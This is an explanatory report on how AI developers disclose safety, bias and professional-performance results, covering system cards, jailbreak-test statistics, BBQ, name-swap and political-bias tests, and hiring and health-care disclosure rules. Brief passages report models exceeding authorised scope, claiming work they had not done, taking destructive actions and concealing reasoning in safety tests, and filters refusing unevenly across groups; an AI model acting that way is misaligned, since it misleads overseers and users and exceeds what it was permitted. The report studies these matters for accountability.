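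The Grok 4.5 card reads more like advertising, which fits Wan and colleagues' explanation of why companies publish capability scores. Given this new purpose, customers can no longer assume that an xAI card is mainly about safety. The change doesn't show that xAI tested Grok 4.5 less than its predecessor.

xAI also had some reason to regret publishing more. In August 2025 it published a safety policy, and soon afterwards it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The evidence came from the company's own documents. A developer that publishes neither a policy nor any results can't be caught in this way.

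Results may also disappear because the tests have become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did so well on the company's cyber risk tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic also couldn't use its normal methods to rule out that the model had reached the next level of concern in automating AI research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports with alarm that the company relied on a staff survey instead.

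A developer can reasonably retire a test that every new model passes, but it should say so, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the test was dropped for being obsolete or for producing embarrassing results. A survey of staff is a weak substitute for a test, since the staff have a stake in the release and may disagree about what the question means.

### Models that developers hold back

A company that decides not to release a model usually has no card to publish. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also said that the model was less lazy than earlier ones, and that there is a trade-off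 between persistence and staying within scope.

OpenAI deserves some credit for naming the model and the problem. But Jain's statement included neither the model's score nor the score it needed, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or how strict the standard was.

Leaks provide even less information. In November, unnamed insiders told Axios that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed their reasoning in safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

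### What "no failures" can hide

If a developer reports that a model resisted every jailbreak attempt, readers need to know how many attempts were made to judge the result. With 60 independent attempts and no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is about 4.6% when *p* = 5%. Much higher rates would make 60 failures with no successes very unlikely, so statisticians take roughly 5% as the upper 95% bound. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer (3/60 = 5%).

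The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a test with 60 attempts will miss the weakness about 94% of the time, although about 1,000 of every million attempts would succeed. To bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

How much a published score of 100% shows depends on the number of attempts. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, gave both Claude and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 100% for jailbreak resistance, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. If Holistic AI had made 30 attempts on each, the upper bound on the jailbreak success rate would be about 10%, and with 3,000 attempts it would be about 0.1%. It gave another Chinese model, Kimi K2, 42%, which shows that jailbreaks often work on that model even if the sample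 was fairly small.

The attempts must also be independent. If a tester writes 12 prompts and tries five slight rewordings of each, a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the other four. The 60 attempts then provide little more information than 12 would, and the upper bound rises to about 22%. That bound also assumes that the prompts resemble what real attackers would try. A developer should therefore publish both the number of different prompts it used and the total number of attempts.

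### Selective reporting

The 5% bound also assumes that the developer would have published the result whatever it was. A company that runs many tests and publishes only the best results can give a false overall impression even if every published number is true.

If a developer tries ten jailbreaking methods on a model, 60 times each, and every method has a true success rate of 5%, an average of 30 of the 600 attempts will succeed. But there is a 38% chance that at least one method will fail all 60 times. The developer could then announce that its model "resisted all 60 attempts" with that method. Readers who saw only this announcement would think the model might be unbreakable, although the other nine tests would show them that it fails at a steady rate.

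No one has shown that developers routinely publish safety test results selectively, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect. There is better evidence for capability tests. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study. Wan and colleagues cite the study in warning that leaderboards are often flawed. A company that can test many versions and choose which scores to reveal will tend to look better than one that tests a single version.

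Developers do publish some unfavourable safety results, such as DeepSeek's jailbreak figure. Forkast notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 described the model claiming to have done work it hadn't, taking destructive actions and going beyond what users intended. These disclosures don't rule out selective reporting, because a company may publish a moderately bad result and withhold a worse one.

Medical researchers reduce the same problem by registering trials in advance, so that others can see when a result is missing. An AI developer could similarly publish a list of its planned safety tests, with a short description of each, before running them. After the release, it would report every result or explain each omission. The list needn't include prompts, and the company could add tests later if it labelled them as additions.

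## Do developers report that outputs differ between groups of people?

Some AI developers test whether their models treat groups of people differently, but they usually publish one combined result for all groups. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of stereotypes about age, race, gender, disability and social class, but gives no separate result for each category. Language is the main exception, because several developers publish a score for each language they test.

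### How an average hides a group

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 questions, 900 from people in group A and 100 from people in group B. The model answers 96% of group A's questions correctly and 76% of group B's. Its average accuracy is 94%:

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 76% = 94%

People in group B get a wrong answer about one time in four, six times the rate for group A, but someone who saw only the average would expect about one in 17. Group B asks a tenth of the questions and receives 40% of the wrong answers (24 out of 60). If the model's accuracy for group B fell by ten points, the average would drop by only one point, and the company could easily mistake that for noise.

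With only 100 questions from group B, the 95% margin of error on its 76% is about eight points either way. Even the top of that range, about 84%, is far below 96%, so the company could report the gap with confidence. It would need more questions to report a useful figure for a smaller group, such as older women within group B. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include such combinations because a model can work well for women overall and for older people overall but badly for older women.

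### Three kinds of disparity

A model may be less accurate for one group than for another. It might answer medical questions correctly in French and get the same questions wrong in Yoruba.

A model may also give different answers to people who make the same request. If users called Amanda and John both ask for career advice, the model might suggest nursing to one and engineering to the other, and every fact in both answers could still be right.

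Stereotyped statements are a separate problem because they can harm people who never use the model. A model that always makes the criminal in a story an immigrant may still work well for immigrant users in other respects.

A test for one of these problems can easily miss the others. It is also sometimes correct to treat groups differently. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits to users under 18, and its system card reports separate results for these users in six categories, including eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods. A developer that publishes results by group therefore has to explain which differences it intended.

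### BBQ, a test of stereotypes

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2021, is the stereotype test that appears most often in developers' documents. Each question describes two people and asks which one did something. In one of Anthropic's examples, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to say which one was forgetful.

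In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model that picks the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype. The "disambiguated" version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names, so the 22-year-old is the correct answer. This version tests whether the model still answers correctly when the evidence contradicts the stereotype.

For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is:

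(1 − accuracy) × (2 × the biased share of committed answers − 1)

A committed answer is one that names a person instead of answering "unknown". Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly answers "unknown" to 90 and names someone in the other 10, following the stereotype in eight of them. Its accuracy is 0.9 and the biased share is 0.8, so its score is:

(1 − 0.9) × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

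The score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's guesses lean towards stereotypes, and a negative score means they lean away from them. Zero can mean either that the model never guesses or that its guesses are evenly balanced.

Very different models can get the same score. A model that guessed 40 times out of 100 and followed the stereotype in 23 of those guesses would also score 0.06. It guesses often with a slight bias, whereas the first model rarely guesses but is strongly biased when it does. Readers need the accuracy as well as the bias score to tell them apart.

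Anthropic publishes both, for both versions of the questions:

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 0.03% | 89.9% | −0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.02% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.55% | 72.4% | 1.77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 84.1% | −1.84% |

The ambiguous questions are now too easy to reveal much about these models. Sonnet 5's bias score is only 0.55%, mainly because the model guessed on just 1.4% of the questions. If Anthropic used the standard formula, about 70% of those guesses followed the stereotype.

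The disambiguated results are more informative, because a model that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions and get all the others wrong. Sonnet 5 got more than a quarter of the disambiguated questions wrong, although the text contained the answer. Mythos 5.1 did much better but overcorrected mildly, as it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

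All the figures in the table are totals, so biases in opposite directions can cancel out. A model that scored 10% on questions about age and −10% on the same number of questions about religion would score zero overall. The benchmark labels the group each question concerns, so Anthropic could publish the breakdown without collecting new data.

BBQ has other limits. It tests for stereotypes that are familiar in the United States, and its questions have been online for years, so models may have seen them in training. It is also a multiple-choice test, while most people ask chatbots for open-ended help. A model that declines to call a 78-year-old forgetful on the test can still show bias in open-ended writing, for example by writing condescending emails to pensioners.

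### Name-swap tests

A tester can check for different treatment by sending a model the same request twice and changing only the user's name. Names suggest a person's gender and often their race, so a consistent difference between the answers is evidence that the model is responding to gender or race.

In October 2024, OpenAI published a large study that tested six of its models on 66 tasks in nine areas, using names associated with two genders and four races. ChatGPT can store a user's name between conversations, so the name could affect the responses users get even if they have never mentioned their gender or race.

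The researchers compared answers across millions of interactions, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so comparing single pairs doesn't work well. People couldn't read that many private conversations, so OpenAI used another language model to judge whether the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Human raters checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with them more often about gender than about race.

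In one example, an older model answered a request for simple "ECE" projects with early childhood education projects for a user called Jessica, and electrical and computer engineering projects for a user called William. Either answer is reasonable alone, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to object.

OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some tasks with older models. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, produced them more often than factual ones. Even a rate of 0.1% would affect many people because ChatGPT answers so many questions.

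The study was better evidence about real use than BBQ is, but it used mostly names common in the United States, included only conversations in English, and treated gender as binary. Its harm rating covered only stereotypes, so a model could have given one group duller or less accurate answers without changing the 0.1% figure.

OpenAI had also reported a related test in its system card for o1, from December 2024. The model made decisions about imaginary people whose age, gender and race varied, sometimes stated outright and sometimes implied by a name, and OpenAI reported how much each characteristic changed the decisions. The fairness section of the GPT-5 card, published eight months later, covered only BBQ. OpenAI gave no reason in the card for leaving out the decision test, which had produced more detailed results than BBQ. It may have kept running the test without publishing the results.

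### Tests of political even-handedness

Companies have recently put more effort into reporting political bias. The Trump administration's procurement rules on the subject give them a commercial reason to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that accusations of bias can now become serious business risks for OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. No American government customer puts similar pressure on these companies to publish results by race or religion.

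Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test that works much like a name swap. It consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the two prompts in each pair take opposite political positions. One might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws, for example, and the other for an essay against them. A Claude model then grades the answers on three measures:

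- whether the model engaged with both prompts in similar depth and quality
- whether it acknowledged opposing views
- whether it refused to answer

Anthropic tested six models in November 2025. On the first measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which eWeek's *Anthropic* calls "basically a statistical tie". GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. To its credit, Anthropic published the ranking even though two competitors' models scored higher than its own.

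The models ranked differently on the other two measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, fewer than Llama 4's 31%. Llama 4 refused 9% of the prompts, compared with 3% to 5% for the Claude models and almost none for Grok 4. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention the other side of an argument would choose a different model from someone who wants it to help both sides equally.

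A company that uses its own model as the grader could be rewarding answers that resemble that model's. To check this, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 of the prompts. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which had the lowest score, 66%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders therefore applied different standards of even-handedness, and Llama 4's score depends partly on which standard is used.

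When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. That is much lower than Anthropic's figure of 9%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the companies used different prompts, but neither is much use to a reader who hasn't seen those prompts.

Anthropic now includes the test in its system cards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic attributes the improvement in even-handedness to requests for humorous stories that argue for a position and requests to persuade the user of one. It also tested the public version on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to treat different viewpoints evenly. Publishing both results helps businesses that build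 their own products on Claude, since they may not include that instruction.

The results still don't show which side the model favours. A refusal rate of 2.1% is about 57 of the 2,700 prompts, but readers can't tell how many of those came from the left or the right. A score of 98.3% leaves little room for a large bias, but anyone worried about bias would want to know its direction.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that strongly worded liberal prompts pulled its models away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Its test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, asking about each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal wording to strongly conservative. A grader model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

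OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than earlier models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out that OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. The 30% is a relative figure, so readers need the starting score to judge its size. OpenAI separately estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, which suggests that bias in ordinary use was already low.

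Anthropic compares two answers, while OpenAI compares one answer with its written rules for how a model should behave. A model that gave equally slanted help to both sides could do well on Anthropic's test and badly on OpenAI's. Neither score measures factual accuracy, and on some questions an accurate answer will please one side more than the other.

### What the main developers report

The table covers system cards, model cards and technical reports from seven developers, dated January 2024 to September 2026. Most of the companies have released newer models since, so the table shows how reporting varies but not which company reports most today.

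| Developer and model | Gender, race or religion | Political side | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Totals only | One score for both sides together | Averages only |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Totals only | Not in the card; later study compares liberal and conservative wording | Score for each language |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | No figures | No figures | Averages only |
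| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | No figures | Average only | No separate scores |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | No figures | Overall rates, in the launch post | Averages only |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | No figures | No figures | Different tests in English and Chinese |
| Mistral, Mixtral (January 2024) | Average for each characteristic, with the spread between groups | Average for political ideology, with the spread | Score for each of four languages |

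None of the seven gives a result for a particular group, such as women or Muslims. Mixtral's report, the oldest in the table, comes closest. Mistral used a test called BOLD, which measures how positively a model writes about different kinds of people, and published the average and the spread for gender, race, religion and political ideology. A large spread for religion would show that the model writes more positively about some religions than others, but not which ones.

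Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper from the advertising company Criteo's research lab, discuss several of the same documents. They describe Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro as mainly about safety and review processes, and say DeepSeek's V3 report contains little or no explicit discussion of bias. DeepSeek's later paper on DeepSeek-R1, published in September 2025, included a BBQ result and a comparison of the model's safety in about 50 languages.

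Anthropic's system cards from May, June and September 2026 cover political bias, BBQ and election integrity under the same three headings. Anthropic updated the software it uses to run BBQ before the September card, and warns that the scores for older models differ slightly from those it published earlier.

### Languages and dialects

Companies probably report on languages more readily because languages are easier to test. A tester can translate a set of questions without knowing anything about the people who will use the model. Languages also correspond to markets, so a good score in Hindi or Portuguese helps sell the product.

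Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos 5.1 card that "output quality varies by language", but the card doesn't show by how much. On Global MMLU, a general knowledge test, the model averaged 94.0% across 42 languages that range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. On MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, it averaged 93.0%.

An average over so many languages can hide a very bad result in one of them. If a model scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the remaining one, its average would be 94.0%. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.1 has a gap that large, and its high average rules out poor results in many languages at once. But a Chichewa speaker can't learn from the card whether the model works well in Chichewa. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gave a score for each language it covered, and Yoruba had the lowest.

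Safety results have the same weakness. Anthropic's figures for single requests about child safety, self-harm and eating disorders combine all the languages it tested. Without a system prompt, the public version of Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.30% of risky messages about suicide and self-harm. If the failures were concentrated in one or two languages, the rate for speakers of those languages would be considerably lower.

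Reports of differences between dialects of the same language are harder to find in these documents. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models statements with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, and asked the models to judge the speakers. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in imaginary trials. The same models often made positive statements when asked directly about Black people.

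BBQ would probably miss bias based on dialect, because its questions name the group. A model can learn to be careful when a prompt mentions race and still respond differently depending on the dialect a person writes in. Developers could test for this by rewriting existing questions in several dialects. They would need help from people who speak those dialects, but no personal data about users.

### Fairness Cards

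Vladimirova and colleagues argue that bias in generative models persists mainly because evaluations are too inconsistent to show what works. They say developers already have many ways to reduce bias but cannot tell whether any of them has made a model fairer or only changed its answers to one set of prompts.

The researchers support this with an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They had it write about Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt, each with five wordings, and ran every prompt ten times with different settings and random starting points, which gave 3,200 answers. They then counted how often the answers contained words from a list of stereotypes.

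| Kind of prompt | Share of answers with stereotyped words, for the worst-affected group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List the main points of a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write an HR memo | 4% |

An auditor using a 5% threshold would pass the model after testing only memos and fail it after testing only stories, and both audits would be accurate. The worst group's rate also varied by chance, from 9.4% to 12.5%, when the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the random starting point.

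The experiment shows convincingly that the choice of prompts can decide the verdict, but it is weaker evidence about unfairness between groups. With the story prompts, all four groups were above 5%, and over the whole experiment the groups looked nearly the same. The large change was in how often the model used stereotyped language about anyone. The study also covers only one small, fairly old model, and its word list can't distinguish a story that endorses a stereotype from one that criticises it. Vladimirova and colleagues say they would consider their proposal less urgent if large studies found stable results across prompts, but nobody has yet done such a study on the biggest models.

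Testers often ignore refusals. If a model declines to discuss one religion but answers freely about another, a tester who looks only at completed answers will miss the difference. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) found that safety filters refused at different rates depending on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation involved. A developer could therefore lower its stereotype score by making the model refuse more often, and the affected group would get less help.

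Their solution is a Fairness Card, a short document to accompany a model, a product or a research paper that claims an improvement in fairness. It has eight parts:

- the model and version, and how the product differs from the underlying model
- the intended users and uses
- which harms the developer considered, and from whose point of view
- which groups and combinations of groups it tested, and how it defined them
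- the prompts, settings, number of samples and treatment of refusals
- the measures, the graders and the pass marks
- what the developer did to reduce bias, and what that made worse
- how it will monitor the model after release

Much of this overlaps with what any test report should contain and with Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards. The main additions are the groups, the refusals and the side effects. Academic papers could use a shorter version. Commercial developers would have to describe the whole product, including its system prompt and filters.

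Anthropic's BBQ results would fill in part of such a card, because the company names the model, gives the settings and explains how to read the scores. But it would have to add results for each group, margins of error, and some account of combinations such as race and gender, which would take up perhaps a page in a card of more than 200 pages.

A Fairness Card would not make a model fairer, as its proposers accept. A company could choose prompts that make its model look fair and describe them in full. Critics also worry that companies would treat the card as a formality, or cite it as proof that they are fair. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so readers can see a company's choices and disagree with them. This is a reasonable answer as long as someone reads the cards critically. A researcher who saw that a company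 had tested only office memos could at least run the story prompts.

### Objections to publishing group results

The most practical objection is that information about race, religion or sexuality is sensitive. Companies often don't know this about their users, and many people would not want them to find out. European data protection law restricts processing this information, although the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

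The privacy objection applies to some tests more than others. BBQ uses imaginary people, name-swap tests use invented names, and language tests use translated questions, so none of them requires the developer to know anything about a real user. Privacy is therefore a poor explanation for publishing only a total BBQ score. A company does need sensitive data to measure how well its product works for, say, Muslim customers, but even then it could recruit volunteers, publish only combined figures and leave out very small groups.

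Categories also differ between countries. The four racial groups in OpenAI's name study make sense in the United States but would miss caste in India and many ethnic divisions in Nigeria. The same name can suggest different things in London and Jakarta. France tightly restricts the collection of ethnic statistics by law. A developer that used American categories to report worldwide results would make them look more complete than they are.

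A company can state which country its categories come from and add categories for its larger markets. Researchers have already adapted the BBQ bias benchmark for other places, including South Korea, where they replaced stereotypes that didn't apply and added local ones. Readers would learn more from incomplete, clearly labelled results than from a worldwide total based on the same American categories but not labelled as such.

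Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can specify in advance what a fair outcome would be for a system with so many uses, but that one can specify the steps that developers and deployers (the organisations that put a model to use in a particular setting) should follow. Under their approach, a developer could publish general results by language and group, and a deployer who knows the local population could test the product on the people it will affect.

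The most fundamental objection is that measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a filter checks for abusive comments in two online communities with 1,000 comments each. Community A has 100 abusive comments and community B has 300. In both, the filter catches 80% of the abusive comments and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, so it seems to treat the communities equally.

| | Community A | Community B |
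|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flagged comments that are abusive | 47% | 77% |

Yet most of the comments the filter flags in community A are harmless, while about three-quarters of those it flags in community B are abusive. People in A could reasonably complain that a flag is weaker evidence of abuse in their community. The company can adjust the filter so that the abusive share of flagged comments is the same in both communities, but the error rates would then differ. Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, proved that no imperfect system can equalize both the shares and the error rates when the underlying rates, here of abuse, differ between groups.

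A developer therefore can't honestly promise that its model is fair by every definition, and a single fairness score will always favour one definition over another. But the conflict is only between possible goals for the filter, so the company can still publish all six numbers in the table. People in either community could then see which definition the company had chosen and what they lost by that choice.

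## What is reported about uneven results across sectors such as hiring and health care?

Developers of general-purpose models publish scores for professional work, but mostly as one total covering many occupations. By contrast, New York City requires employers to publish how often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race. American hospitals get some fairness information about the predictive tools in their record software, but the federal requirement to provide it ends on 28 December 2026.

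### GDPval

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the company's main test of professional work. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output, including finance, government, health care and manufacturing. Within each sector, OpenAI looked for high-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks involve no physical work. The health care results therefore cover the documents that staff produce, not physical examinations of patients.

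OpenAI built the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert compares the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the model gets a win, a tie or a loss. According to Epoch AI, the test has 1,320 tasks, and its public leaderboard lists both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses, for example, has a win rate of 40%, but its developer can also say that it matched or beat professionals 60% of the time.

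In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. Three months later OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2. Both figures combine all 44 occupations, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a breakdown by sector for its 2026 models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, lists professional work as a whole among the fields in which the model leads, a category too broad to help a bank or a hospital decide whether to buy it.

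Total scores on GDPval can hide large differences between file types. The Decoder (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain text (22%) but worse on Excel (36%). An office that mostly writes plain text might therefore choose a different model from one that mostly builds spreadsheets. These figures can't be converted into results for sectors, because most occupations use several kinds of file.

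OpenAI has also made too few tasks public to produce reliable results for each sector. It has released 220, five for each occupation and about 24 for each sector. If a model won half of 24 comparisons, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Using all 1,320 tasks would reduce it to about eight points, small enough to detect a large gap between, say, finance and health care.

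### Scores for health, law and finance

Some tests cover a single field. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model scored 46.2% on the hardest of these conversations. OpenAI also includes HealthBench in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.7% on Finance Agent, a test of the research that financial analysts do. Harvey, which builds legal products on such models, scored the same model at 90.2% on its own test of legal work. Both developers have since released newer models.

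Readers can use these scores to compare two models on the same test, but not to compare one model's performance in law and medicine or to conclude that AI is twice as good at law. OpenAI chose the hard HealthBench conversations because models did badly on them, and Harvey's test has its own questions and marking scheme.

Independent testers often publish overall figures too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, on a test of knowledge in fields that include health and law. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. A law firm would want the rate for legal questions, which could be well above or below 51%.

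### Why a good score may not carry over to a product

OpenAI accepts that GDPval has limits. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* quotes the company as saying most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks". Real work rarely arrives as a clear request with the right files attached, and an employee often has to first find out what the client wants.

A product also differs from the model inside it, because the company selling it adds instructions, connects it to customers' data and decides when a person must approve the output. GDPval's scoring doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is, so a dull slide and a recommendation of a fatal dose each count as one loss.

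The people a product serves may also differ from those in the test. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

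Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis tool gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. At the alert level studied, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A chatbot with a high medical score could also perform worse in a hospital than that score suggests, although Epic's tool was not a general-purpose model.

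### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers and employment agencies to have a recent independent bias audit before using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion. They must repeat the audit every year. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, adds that they must notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance.

The employer or agency must publish the results, even if a software company built the tool and arranged the audit. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the summary on its website must describe the audit and the data sources, and give impact ratios for different groups. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties starting at $500.

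An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the most successful group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool recommends 400 of the men and 280 of the women for an interview:

- selection rate for men: 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40%
- selection rate for women: 280 ÷ 1,000 = 28%
- impact ratio for women: 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

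The tool selects women 70% as often as men. American regulators have long used 80% as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as possible evidence of discrimination. The tool would have to recommend at least 320 women to reach 80%.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected candidate could cite the figure in court.

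For tools that score people instead of choosing them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and compares those shares in the same way. Auditors must report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. They can leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they don't have to examine age or disability.

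### What an impact ratio can miss

A tool with a low ratio may still be fair, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. A tool could also have a ratio of 1 and be unfair, for example if it selected men and women equally often but chose the best men and a random set of women.

Impact ratios based on small samples are also unreliable. If only 50 women had applied and the tool had recommended 14, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

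An employer can sometimes also use an audit based on the combined records of many of a vendor's customers. The tool could disadvantage women at one company and favour them at another, and both companies would publish the same reassuring ratio.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identify problems with data reliability, the choice of groups and the ratio itself. They work for Eticas, which has built software for these audits, so they have a stake in the subject as well as direct experience of it.

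### How many employers comply?

Few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar total, 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

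These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one they use. The city's rules make that fairly easy, because a tool counts only if its output replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor in the decision. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat a score as one factor among several, and outsiders can't check.

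An employer that gets an unfavorable audit result can stop using the tool and publish nothing, so published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city has done little to find out which explanation is right. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases that the department had missed.

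This is strong evidence that the department's checks were weak. It doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the cases are only potential violations and one company could account for several.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe further problems, including inconsistent handling of complaints and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More active checks would help, since rejected candidates rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain about it.

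### Predictive tools in health-record software

In health care, the main disclosure rule applies to software companies. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of doctors reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

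Since January 2025, companies have had to supply 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they offer in certified software. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule defines these tools as technology that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Examples include sepsis alerts and scores for the risk that a patient will return to hospital.

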